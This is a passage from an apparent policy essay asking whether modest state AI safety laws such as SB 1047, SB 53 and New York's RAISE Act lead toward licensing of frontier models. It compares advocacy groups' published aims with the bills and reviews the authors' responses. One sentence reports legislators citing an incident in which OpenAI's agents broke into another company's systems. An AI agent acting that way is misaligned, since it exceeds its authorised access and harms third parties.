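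This exchange is good evidence that at least some supporters saw the bills as a foundation. It also shows how that could work, since a later legislature could reuse the definitions and the auditors' methods. But the writer admitted being unsure what the bills' authors intended, and "more teeth" could mean higher fines, compulsory safety standards or a licence. The plan also depended on a science of auditing that no bill could create by itself.

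### What supporters wanted after SB 53

After SB 53 passed, mainstream supporters said openly that they wanted more. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, published a paper on why the law would be inadequate as a national standard. It called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency", the same "first step" wording that some opponents used. The paper listed four things the law lacked that a federal law should include.

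- **Verification.** Nobody systematically checks whether a company keeps its commitments. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and it wanted outside audits.
- **Standards.** A company could write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group wanted agencies to set standards and hold companies to them.
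- **Updating.** An agency should be able to change which models and developers the law covers and what they must report.
- **Emergency response.** Federal experts should have "appropriate legal authorities" to act if a catastrophe was happening or about to happen.

None of the four is a licence, because a developer that met an agency's standards and underwent its audits could release a model without asking permission. Opponents of delegated power still had good reason to object to the third item. The group's proposal would have given a federal agency the kind of power that legislators had taken out of SB 53. The group accepted that California could leave changes to its legislature, which passes hundreds of bills a year, but argued that Congress was too slow to keep a federal law up to date.

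The emergency clause comes closest to shutdown powers, but the paper did not specify which powers would be appropriate. They might have been limited to demanding information and coordinating a response, or might have included ordering a model to be switched off. A critic could fairly ask the group which it meant.

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor and co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was more specific in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). She wrote that the laws in California, New York and Illinois left developers "grading their own homework", and that "Independent verification is the next step". She compared the verification she wanted to a crash test, in which an outside body tests the product itself instead of only checking that the company kept its word.

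She was defending the Great American AI Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte had been one of the eight recipients of the 2023 letter on licensing. As she described it, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide how much risk was acceptable, and private verification organisations would monitor the most powerful models and report at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

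Under this scheme, the government would license the verifiers, and developers would not need a licence for each model. As under the first version of the RAISE Act, officials would have to go to court if they thought a model too dangerous. But Hadfield's next step goes well beyond disclosure, because the government would set a safety standard for the model and could enforce it before release. Opponents who predicted only that disclosure laws would lead supporters to ask for stronger rules were right about her.

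The Future of Life Institute was less precise about what came next. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, released after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the institute's head of US policy said that "more work remains" but that lawmakers had begun to establish basic protections (Kleinman, 2025). He compared these protections with the safeguards for medicines, aircraft and sandwich shops. The first two comparisons point toward licensing, since companies need official approval to sell a new drug or fly passengers in a new type of aircraft. In the statement, though, he called for strong federal safety standards and did not ask for licensing.

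His institute, the Future of Life Institute, had published more demanding plans elsewhere. In its recommendations on the Senate's AI roadmap, it proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, letting auditors prohibit a release, and creating a central federal authority. Together with the 2023 letter, these proposals make it the organisation that best fits the opponents' description. It wanted something like licensing, and although it did not sponsor SB 53, it welcomed the bill as the beginning of a larger effort. The institute also presented the signing as a landmark for the AI safety movement and a sign of the movement's momentum. Volokh's account of political momentum depends on other people seeing the law that way.

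### Groups that wanted licences or a halt

The organisations with the most far-reaching aims mostly did not rely on modest bills to achieve them. The Center for AI Policy, introducing itself on LessWrong in 2023, said its legislation would create a federal authority to monitor hardware and "license frontier AI development". It therefore stated its final goal publicly from the start, and even the first drafts it offered to Congress included permits.

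The group did describe a registry of AI chips as an initial step toward controls on them, in evidence its executive director gave to a federal advisory committee that October (Larsen, 2023, *NAIAC Public Comment*). This is a clear case of an advocate planning to move from collecting information to imposing controls, and it supports opponents who distrust registries. None of the four state bills contains a chip registry, although SB 1047's know-your-customer rules were a little like one.

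ControlAI, another campaign group, wanted both licensing and a long halt. In its brief for American policymakers, it proposed a regulator that would license frontier developers so that their models posed no risk to the public "before, during, and after development". Fees from developers could fund the regulator, just as industry fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration.

The group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. In the first, countries would adopt laws and institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years. In the second, an international system would stop rivalry between countries from undoing those controls. People would wait until the third to try to build transformative AI that they could keep under control. The plan proceeds in stages, but its first phase already includes prohibitions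 and licensing, so a law like SB 53 would fall far short of that phase.

Since 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has pursued a worldwide shutdown by trying to persuade policymakers that building superintelligence would kill everyone. It thinks they will pass strong enough laws only if they believe this. A legislator who voted for SB 53 because it imposed little burden and did no harm would not have been persuaded in the way MIRI thinks necessary. But MIRI does care about precedent in at least one area. In response to the NTIA's questions about open models, it wanted the rules on releasing weights to set a good precedent for future systems (MIRI 2024).

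PauseAI, a campaign group, seeks an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. It has also suggested requiring approval for training runs above a certain size, giving as an example one billion parameters, which is fewer than the 1.5 billion in OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Someone who wants a limit like that gains little from a law that lets developers train models of any size as long as they publish a safety framework.

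These groups' published plans rely on treaties, federal statutes or a change in what policymakers believe, and the groups would have made the same demands if all four state bills had failed. They might still have used the state bills if those had passed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interest in precedent shows that a group seeking a halt can also care about smaller rules.

### Fears that a weak law would delay a strong one

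Some people who wanted strict rules worried that modest laws would make stricter ones harder to pass. When SB 53 still required audits starting in 2030, one online critic called the bill "almost good" but wrote that by then "we may already be dead". The critic feared that policymakers might see that an audit law existed, decide that they had dealt with the problem, and not require audits by 2026 or 2027.

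Another participant replied that other states and Congress could still act sooner, and saw no obvious reason why a California law would make them less likely to. The critic conceded that the risk was only a possibility. California dropped the clause, so the prediction was never properly tested.

This worry is the slippery-slope argument in reverse. The disagreement matters because both sides had a reason to get the answer right. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years don't have time for a gradual strategy that takes ten. Their doubts about modest bills are therefore evidence that those bills were not an obvious route to stricter laws, though weak evidence, since the critic was guessing too.

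Other backers made their next demand depend on new evidence. In its June 2023 response to the NTIA, more than two years before it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2023) recommended a plan in stages. The government would first fund research into safety evaluations and use it to establish a risk threshold. The law would make evaluations compulsory only after that, and the threshold was supposed to determine whether this second stage was necessary.

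Dario Amodei's 2026 proposal went much further, calling for AI testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies aircraft designs before airlines may fly them, so an AI regulator that worked the same way would in effect be a licensing authority.

The opponents predicted a stricter request soon after SB 53, but Anthropic's earlier position would also imply one if the company now thought the evidence of danger was much stronger. AI models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so the dates alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

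The Center for AI Safety's priorities moved in another direction. Its early one-page document, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, recommended legal liability, closer scrutiny of how companies build models, and human oversight, but did not mention licences. The group then supported licensing in its response to the NTIA. A later proposal from its action fund focused on preventing the spread of dangerous technology, deterring rivals and keeping America competitive. The "comprehensive licensing and notification regime" in that proposal applied to AI chips under export control.

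An exporter would need permission to ship those chips abroad, but an American company could still train and release a model without permission. The change of emphasis makes it harder to describe SB 1047 as one stage of a fixed plan, because a group following such a plan would presumably have kept asking for the next stage. It doesn't prove that the group had given up on licensing models.

### After SB 1047 failed

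Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 prompted talk of tougher bills. Dean W. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, wrote the next day that some of its supporters seemed to be "threatening a kind of revenge arc". In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he quoted Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who asked whether people worried about extinction should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". Such a bill would have combined SB 1047 with rules on the concerns of unions and actors, disinformation, AI ethics and current safety problems.

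Wiblin was asking a question rather than announcing a plan, but a coalition of this kind had already begun to form. Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047, and Ball noted that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Other supporters warned that the bill had been the best deal the technology industry would ever get, and that people with much less sympathy for Silicon Valley would set the terms next time.

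The supporters were threatening a harsher bill because the modest one had failed, which is the opposite of a foot-in-the-door strategy, though opponents could take the threat as proof that the movement would always come back for more. If the threat was serious, SB 1047 would have belonged in the third row of the earlier table of invented cases, where passing a modest bill relieves the pressure for a strict one. But the supporters had just lost a political fight, so they had an obvious reason to claim that the winners would regret it.

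The threatened bill also might not have led to licensing. Actors wanted protection against imitations of their faces and voices, and unions wanted to protect jobs. Ball expected what he called "use-based" regulation, in which a business must file an assessment each time it uses AI for something important. He thought it was "all too easy to lay on yet another disclosure form". He was predicting that paperwork would keep growing, which could happen without any official gaining the power to approve a frontier model.

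In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom said that California would not abandon its responsibility and that "Safety protocols must be adopted". By his count, he had signed 17 other AI bills from the same session. The pressure for more AI law in California therefore came partly from Newsom himself, and it remained after the bill's defeat.

Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces and asked whether there should be audits, whistleblower protections, or some kind of transparency requirement. SB 53, the following year's bill, was much closer to his suggestion than to Wiblin's. It kept transparency and whistleblower protections but not the audits. Encode, which had recruited the actors, sponsored this smaller bill.

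### The organisations side by side

The table gives each organisation's role in the state bills, its published aim, and how it connected the two.

| Organisation | Role in the bills | Published end state | Did it call a bill a step toward that end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its action fund | Co-sponsor of SB 1047 | Licensing of frontier models (2023); later, export licences for chips | No; it asked a federal agency for licensing directly |
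| Encode | Co-sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53 | Tiered federal licensing (2023) | No; it asked Congress for licensing directly |
| Secure AI Project | Co-sponsor of SB 53 | No licensing plan among those that opponents listed | No such statement in the opponents' evidence |
| Center for AI Policy | Not a sponsor | Federal licensing, hardware monitoring and emergency powers | Not the state bills; it called a chip registry an initial step toward hardware controls |
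| Future of Life Institute | Not a sponsor; praised SB 53 | Federal authority, with auditors able to prohibit release | In part; it spoke of basic protections and said more work remained |
| MIRI | Not a sponsor | Worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development | No; its plan does not rely on the bills |
| PauseAI | Not a sponsor | International treaty to pause training | No; its plan does not rely on the bills |
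| ControlAI | Not a sponsor | Licensing of developers; no superintelligence for 20 years | No; its plan does not rely on the bills |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not a sponsor; praised SB 53 | Federal verification, standards, updating and emergency powers | Yes; it called SB 53 a good first step |
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53 | Compulsory evaluations above a risk threshold (2023); testing regime in the style of aviation (2026) | In part; its 2023 plan had stages that depended on evidence |

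Opponents were right that backers planned a next step. Americans for Responsible Innovation spoke of a next step, Anthropic had set out stages in 2023, and *What is SB 1047 for?* called the bill one piece of a larger machine. Anyone who told legislators that disclosure would satisfy supporters was mistaken.

The evidence that advocates saw licensing as the next step is more mixed. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors had asked for licensing, as had one of SB 53's sponsors. But the people who explained what should follow the bills usually named audits, verification or enforceable standards. The organisations that asked for licensing rarely described a state bill as a step toward it, though the Future of Life Institute came closest. None of them laid out the stages as plainly as Pete Shields did for handguns.

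### Was the plan hidden?

These groups supported licensing openly, and anyone could have confirmed this in a few minutes. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute put the word "licensing" in the title of an open letter, the Center for AI Policy announced its aim when it introduced itself, and the Center for AI Safety told its newsletter's readers what it had recommended to the NTIA.

The better complaint is that few people would have looked for these plans. Groups sent their detailed proposals mainly to agencies and congressional staff, while the public debate over SB 1047 was about a bill that supporters called "light touch". A Californian who followed only that debate might have been surprised to learn what two of the sponsors had asked for a year earlier. The sponsors had no duty to present their whole programme with every bill, but they could have expected opponents to find it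 and would have been more convincing if they had brought it up themselves.

The Center for AI Safety has the most to explain. In the same newsletter, it told readers that startups and open-source developers would "likely be unaffected" by licensing, because current proposals covered only a small handful of systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. That may have been a fair summary of what other organisations wanted, but the group's own response to the NTIA set a limit of 10^23 operations, low enough to cover the larger Llama 2 models, which Meta released openly that summer. The group had published its support for licensing, but readers of the newsletter would have got the wrong idea of how many developers its own proposal could affect.

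## How did the bills' authors and supporters answer?

Senator Wiener and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who carried the RAISE Act in New York with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, mostly answered their critics by explaining what their bills required. This was often necessary because some critics had the text wrong. But someone who opposed SB 1047 because of where it might lead could have accepted all of Wiener's explanations and still opposed it.

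### Wiener's case from the text

On July 1, 2024, Wiener wrote an open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, two investors campaigning against SB 1047. In the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said the bill "does not require model developers to get permission or a license" from the government and did not ban models above a certain size.

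That was true only in a narrow sense, because a private auditor would have issued the certificate in the version of the bill in print that day. Wiener did not mention the certificate clause, and the legislature removed it two days later.

He was wrong about when the state could sue. He told the investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer skipped its tests or precautions "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the same version, lists court orders available after lesser harm or an imminent threat, and a civil penalty that required neither. The August amendments brought the bill much closer to what he had described.

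Wiener relied most on the companies' own promises. The large AI developers had told the White House that they would test their models for safety, and the bill would hold them to it if their leadership changed or competition became fiercer. This is a good answer to the complaint that the bill cost too much, but a poor one to the foot-in-the-door argument, which it may even support. The companies made their promise voluntarily in 2023, and a year later Wiener was citing it as a reason to make testing compulsory. Anderljung and colleagues had written that voluntary schemes often become foundations for other regulation, and this bill was an example. The bill also went further than the promises by adding fines, which no company had volunteered to pay.

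In August, Wiener brought up licensing himself when he replied to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California who had written to him opposing the bill. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) contrasted its "modest and straightforward" requirements with licensing or pre-clearance, and pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended that approach to the Senate in 2023. The point was fair, since OpenAI had publicly opposed SB 1047, but Wiener left out that two of his bill's sponsors had also asked for licensing in 2023. By May 2025, according to Gioino (2026) in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

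Two other passages in the letter to Lofgren would have worried an opponent who feared later steps. Wiener praised the bill's reliance on federal standards and industry practice because it would let the bill "robustly evolve over time". He also explained that California considers its bills one by one, and that about 30 of the session's 50 or more AI bills were still under consideration. He meant to reassure her that the legislature was dealing with other harms too, but someone who expected regulation to accumulate in small pieces would have seen this as confirmation.

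Wiener's critics had exaggerated more than he had about open models. In *Lies and deception*, a critique of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, Lovely notes the firm's claim that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for any of the listed hazards. The bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Wiener also said that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and that the bill did nothing to stifle open-source development.

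His second claim was too strong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years at OpenAI, supported the bill but described its effect differently. Suppose a developer finds that its model could help almost anyone start a pandemic, trains the model to refuse, and then plans to publish the weights, although a stranger could undo that training in a day. Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that if fear of liability stopped the developer from publishing, that would be "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect". The bill would have left most open models alone and discouraged the release of the most dangerous ones, an effect that a supporter could have defended openly.

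The Assembly committee's statement that SB 1047 created no licensing regime is also a claim about the bill's text. It is useful against the claim that the bill itself imposed licences. But the committee was hardly neutral. It called the requirements "the bare minimum" Californians should expect, and its analysis defended amendments the committee had proposed, including the auditor's certificate.

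### Concessions, and who accepted them

Wiener had asked for amendments early on. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated May 20, he told AI developers that more than three months remained for changes. By July he was complaining that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's reply of August 2, made specific objections to the penalty of perjury, the Frontier Model Division's "unchecked discretion" over the thresholds, court-ordered shutdowns, and rules on fine-tuning that applied regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost. It conceded that Wiener was generally right that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that executives who had to swear to something as uncertain as the size of a future harm would list every risk their lawyers could think of.

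Some of the firm's evidence was poor. To show that the bill would soon cover many startups, it counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but it used the figures for training those models from scratch. The threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and according to Wiener, no publicly released model was yet large enough to be covered.

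Within four weeks, the legislature's August amendments had at least partly met most of these objections. The clearest gain was Anthropic, which wrote to Governor Newsom in what Fortune (2026) calls tentative support of the amended bill. Aaronson, writing while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, quotes Anthropic's judgement that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He lists Meta, OpenAI, "basically the entire VC industry", Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi as still opposed.

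Andreessen Horowitz's letter doesn't support the conclusion that the remaining opponents' earlier objections were insincere. The firm had also argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with commerce between states, that existing criminal law already covered the worst harms, and that government should regulate what companies sell to the public and leave software development alone. Amendments to the details could not have met that last objection, so the firm might sincerely have wanted every change it asked for and still have opposed the amended bill.

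The RAISE Act had a similar reception. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, opposed the original bill but accepted the version that became law, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). It still spent $7.6 million against Bores, even though his concessions had led it to accept the act.

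Both bills shrank under criticism, which is some evidence that their authors weren't following a fixed plan. Opponents can reasonably claim part of the credit, since the bills might have shrunk less without warnings about where they led.

### Starting again with SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener waited for the expert group that Newsom had convened and carried a bill about transparency instead of bringing SB 1047 back. Zeff (2025) reflects this change in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, recalling SB 1047 as the bill that would have made companies liable for harm.

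Ball had reported that the Center for AI Safety effectively wrote SB 1047. SB 53 was harder to describe as the work of one worried organisation, because its approach followed an expert report that the governor had commissioned after vetoing the earlier bill. This answered the suspicion that one group was behind the legislation better than any amendment could have. Anthropic's endorsement also had more force than it had the year before, as the company would have to obey the law and said that it formalised what developers already did.

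Neither point settles what would come next. The California State Senate's September 2026 press release, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, describes New York as having "built on SB 53" and Illinois as the first state to require outside auditors. The laws' authors now present them as a series in which each state goes further than the last. This account leaves out that New York's legislature passed a bill stricter than SB 53 in June 2025 and then cut it back to match California's.

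The press release announced a letter asking AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with independent checks on whether they complied. Wiener, Bores and Gounardes signed it, as did two Illinois legislators. Such a voluntary agreement is quite different from a licence, but Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) added that they did not see it as "a replacement for robust actions" by governments. They cited as a warning an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. An opponent who predicted in 2025 that these legislators would soon want more than disclosure was right, though that doesn't show they wanted more because they had passed the laws.

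### Bores and the super PAC

In December 2025, a radio interviewer asked Bores whether his bill was one of the "onerous and excessive" state laws that a new executive order targeted, and he said "Absolutely not". Like Wiener, he pointed to the companies' own promises, telling Delaware Public Media (2025) that the act was largely based on commitments every company had already made and would stop them from backsliding. The New York State Senate published a similar case for the bill, saying that companies had volunteered safety plans but no law made them keep any.

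The word "largely" matters in that answer because the bill the legislature passed also banned the release of the most dangerous models, as Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) had reported a month earlier. His description became much more accurate once the amendments removed that ban.

In August 2025, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) also argued that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others could hardly call New York's requirements impossible when they had agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice. As with the White House promises, this was a sound reply about feasibility, but it also gave companies a reason to be careful about what they volunteered for.

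When Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, its leaders called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Licensing was not the campaign's main concern. The Carnegie Endowment answered the patchwork charge better than Bores did, by pointing out how closely the signed act followed California's.

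Bores responded by talking about his opponents rather than their argument. Common Dreams reported him as saying that if they were afraid of "people who understand their business regulating their business", "they are telling on themselves". He had a point about competence, since he is a computer scientist who worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade, but an expert regulator can still want too much regulation.

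He later told Gioino that the opposition had always been "a small subset of Silicon Valley" that wanted no AI regulation. But a spokesperson for the group told Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat*, that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong", and the group said it favoured a national framework. Saying so is easy while Congress is doing nothing, but the group had also accepted the amended RAISE Act, which opponents of all regulation would not do.

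In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) called the act the strongest AI safety law in the country and, in the next sentence, "basic transparency" of a kind most industries take for granted. Both descriptions could be true, because the other laws were also weak. His team was more direct about the future, calling the act a "first step" towards robust regulation, as Janssen reports. Bores wrote that the industry feared he would take "the same plan and record of success" to Washington. He never claimed that disclosure was all he wanted, so he and his opponents disagreed about whether the next steps would be good.

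The June 2026 primary was a poor test of that disagreement. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent over $10 million on Bores's side.

The campaign against Bores may have helped create the constituency that the bills' opponents feared. AP reports that one PAC that backed him was set up explicitly to counter Leading the Future. After his defeat he founded a nonprofit called Who Decides, which has raised $10 million to help groups in 11 states develop their own AI agendas. Some of this organising might have happened anyway. Bores says 80% of Americans want more AI regulation, while in an Annenberg survey that Gioino cites, 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little. If demand is that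 high, stricter laws were fairly likely whether or not New York passed the RAISE Act.

Some supporters argued that modest laws would protect the industry from harsher ones. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Bores, the host said that minimal standards might help avoid a crisis, real or perceived, that could lead to "knee jerk" decisions. This is the case in the third row of the earlier table of invented cases, where the bill relieves the pressure for licensing. Of the supporters' replies, this one answers the opponents most directly, because it holds that modest bills make licensing less likely, not more. But it was only a guess about how politicians would behave after a disaster.

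### Would the argument defeat any AI regulation?

Aaronson took the slippery slope more seriously than the bills' authors did. The only strong case he could make for the technology leaders who opposed SB 1047 was that they saw it as a "stalking horse", a harmless-looking proposal that hides a more ambitious one. On this view, the bill's contents don't matter, because once the law recognises that people worried about an AI catastrophe deserve a hearing, they will "take a mile rather than an inch" and destroy the industry.

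He replied that the same argument would work against any AI regulation. Anyone who accepted it would have to think either that AI poses no serious danger or that government should never intervene in markets.

Aaronson is right about the version of the argument he described. If a bill's contents are irrelevant and recognition alone starts the slide toward licensing, then a one-page reporting duty is as dangerous as SB 1047. But few of the opponents' better arguments took that form. Rinehart objected to the discretion a particular agency would have, and his objection would not apply to a bill without that agency. In terms of the earlier formula, Aaronson assumed that every AI law raises the chance of licensing by the same amount. A law with fixed definitions, written by people who don't want licensing, would presumably raise it less than a law that lets an agency rewrite its own thresholds.

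Several opponents accepted other rules and fit neither of Aaronson's two categories. Thierer wanted federal bodies to oversee frontier models, Leading the Future accepted the amended RAISE Act, and Ball, a critic of SB 1047, wrote a disclosure law.

Ilay, a commenter on Aaronson's post, thought the slippery slope was regulating a technology before it had done significant harm, as if the state had regulated the first carmakers before anyone had died in a crash. Someone with this view would accept AI regulation later, once there was harm to learn from. Aaronson answered that people who doubt that today's AI can do serious harm should not mind a liability rule, because it has little effect unless the harm occurs. His answer works for liability but not for the duties to write and file safety plans, which cost money whether or not harm occurs. It also doesn't help with a risk like an engineered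 pandemic, where waiting for the first case may be a terrible way to learn.

Aaronson did not rule out a later step. He wrote that SB 1047 would look irrelevant to people who expect a sudden AI catastrophe, "apart from its unknowable second- and third-order effects". Slippery-slope arguments are about such effects. He also told a reader that "a better bill can always be passed in the future". He may not have meant a stricter bill, but opponents could not be sure of that.

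### What could have reassured a sincere opponent?

A legislator might accept permanent disclosure requirements but never licensing. She already knows that the bill contains no licence, and she wants some reason to think that accepting the bill won't make licensing more likely.

Writing the threshold into the statute prevents an agency from extending the law to new companies, but the law can still cover more of them as training runs grow. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate a developer goes from 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about 20 months, and a rule written for a few very large companies soon covers others that were far below the threshold. The firm compared this to 1990s export limits on supercomputers, which a modern smartphone would exceed. A second threshold in dollars, such as SB 53's $500 million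 in revenue, protects small companies better because it does not become easier to reach as computing gets cheaper.

If a disclosure law expires after, say, five years, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. This suits opponents who worry about inertia or about a small office of regulators becoming permanent. It could also backfire, because each renewal debate gives supporters a chance to ask for more, and by then the companies may have paid for their compliance staff and stopped objecting. Much would depend on whether the legislature had agreed beforehand on how to judge the law's results, as Volokh recommends.

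One legislature cannot bind the next, so a law promising that the state will never require a licence for an AI model could be undone later. Each legislature has the same power to make laws as the one before, and when two statutes conflict, courts generally follow the later one. If California had made such a promise in 2025, its legislature could override it with a licensing law in 2027. Requiring a two-thirds vote for licensing wouldn't help if the requirement were itself an ordinary statute, because a simple majority could repeal it first. The rule prevents politicians who lose an election from continuing to govern through laws their successors couldn't repeal.

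Only a higher kind of law can bind a later legislature. A state constitution can, and so can a ballot initiative in California, where legislators generally cannot amend one without the voters' approval.

A weaker clause would still have some value. A bill could state that nothing in it authorises any official to require approval before a model's release. This would bind agencies and guide courts, though a later legislature could still vote to repeal it. It would have settled most of the argument over the early drafts of SB 1047, when critics feared that the Division would stretch its powers.

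**Federal preemption.** Because valid federal law overrides state law, Congress could require disclosure nationally and forbid the states to go further. Ball (2025) drafted a bargain of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would publish a safety and security framework, including their criteria for stopping training or deployment. In return, for three years, no state could impose new obligations on how developers build, train, evaluate or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

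The draft offers less reassurance against licensing than it appears to. Licensing is not one of the four areas. A state that wanted to require permits for models that could help make biological weapons could reasonably argue that the bar did not apply. The draft does declare that common-law liability suits AI better than "static regulations or licensure", but it does so in a sense-of-Congress section, which expresses an opinion and creates no legal rule.

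The draft's bar on state laws, which an opponent of regulation would most want to keep, ends after three years, while the disclosure section has no expiry date of its own. The draft also lets the Federal Trade Commission make whatever rules are "necessary and appropriate" to carry out the disclosure duties. Rinehart's warning about agencies that push past their limits would apply here too, although this power covers transparency, not approval.

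Some invented numbers show what a broader bar could achieve. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 0.1% chance each year of passing a licensing law, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

A three-year bar that did cover licensing would leave seven years of exposure and lower the figure to about 30%. A bar lasting all ten years would lower it to zero if Congress left the bar in place. In reality, states copy each other, so their decisions are not independent, but the length of the bar would still matter a lot.

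Preemption would not stop a later Congress from repealing the bar on state laws or creating a federal licence, which would apply nationwide. It gives opponents who mainly fear 50 sets of paperwork what they want, but those who mainly fear licensing would be trading many small risks for one larger one. They should accept only if they trust Congress more than the most ambitious state. An executive order offers even less protection, because the next president can revoke it. The December 2025 order also leaves the outcome to the courts, since it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

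This bargain is also risky for supporters of the state laws, who might give up the states' powers and get little in return. Gounardes and Bores, in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, rejected a ten-year bar on state AI regulation, arguing that no industry should escape oversight for so long. Public First Action, a PAC that backed Bores, supports federal regulation but, Janssen reports, wants state laws to stand until the federal rules are robust enough to replace them. Ball's draft would start the federal duties and the bar together, so each side would have to trust Congress not to repeal one half of the bargain later and keep the other.

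## Have small laws led to licensing in other fields?

Knowing how often small laws have grown into large ones would help a legislator decide whether to trust such a bargain. Frontier AI law is too new to show a pattern, but other fields have decades of history.

Opponents chose the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970, as their precedent. OpenAI's own comparison was milder than the version that circulated. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) warned against inadvertently creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". He worried that California would fall behind other states or countries, and he mentioned neither licensing nor SB 53. He asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed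 the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

It was Albergotti who turned the comparison into a slippery slope, and his version is the one worth testing.

### How an environmental report came to cover private building

CEQA makes state and local agencies write an environmental impact report before they undertake certain activities. The report must describe the likely damage, ways to reduce it and alternatives to the activity. For local governments without a conservation plan, the duty applied to "any project they intend to carry out" that might significantly affect the environment, but the act never defined "project". Many people took the word to mean the government's own roads and buildings.

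In 1971 Mono County, California, gave a developer a permit to build condominiums on 5.5 acres at Mammoth Lakes. Local people sued because the county had not written an environmental impact report. The county argued that it didn't need one because the project was private.

The California Supreme Court ruled against the county on September 21, 1972. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors*, Mosk (1972) relied on the act's statement of purpose, which told agencies that "regulate" private activities to give major consideration to preventing environmental damage. Agencies commonly regulate by granting or refusing permits, so he concluded that the legislature had meant the act to cover private projects that needed a permit. He added that the legislature intended the act to give "the fullest possible protection to the environment" that its wording could reasonably support.

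Assemblyman John Knox, the act's principal author, swore that he had always meant it to cover private projects, and the Attorney General agreed with him. Another assemblyman, Carley Porter, swore that it didn't cover them, and the legislature's own lawyer agreed with Porter. A judge whose opinion appeared in the Environmental Law Reporter (1973) thought the legislature could have been clearer about whom the act covered. *Friends of Mammoth*, a law journal's note on the case, was subtitled "Vox Populi or Judicial Social Engineering".

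Opponents of the AI bills might see Knox as proof that a bill's author can want more than its text plainly states. But Mosk mentioned Knox's declaration only in passing, and the conflict between the two men made him wary of relying on either. The act's wording was a sufficient basis for his reading, whatever Knox had wanted.

Legislators could have reversed the ruling, but within eleven weeks they wrote its main holding into the statute and gave some relief to developers who had relied on the old understanding. *People v. County of Kern*, a later case, describes a developer's attempt to use one of the relief provisions, which took effect on December 5, 1972, to save a project the county had approved without a report.

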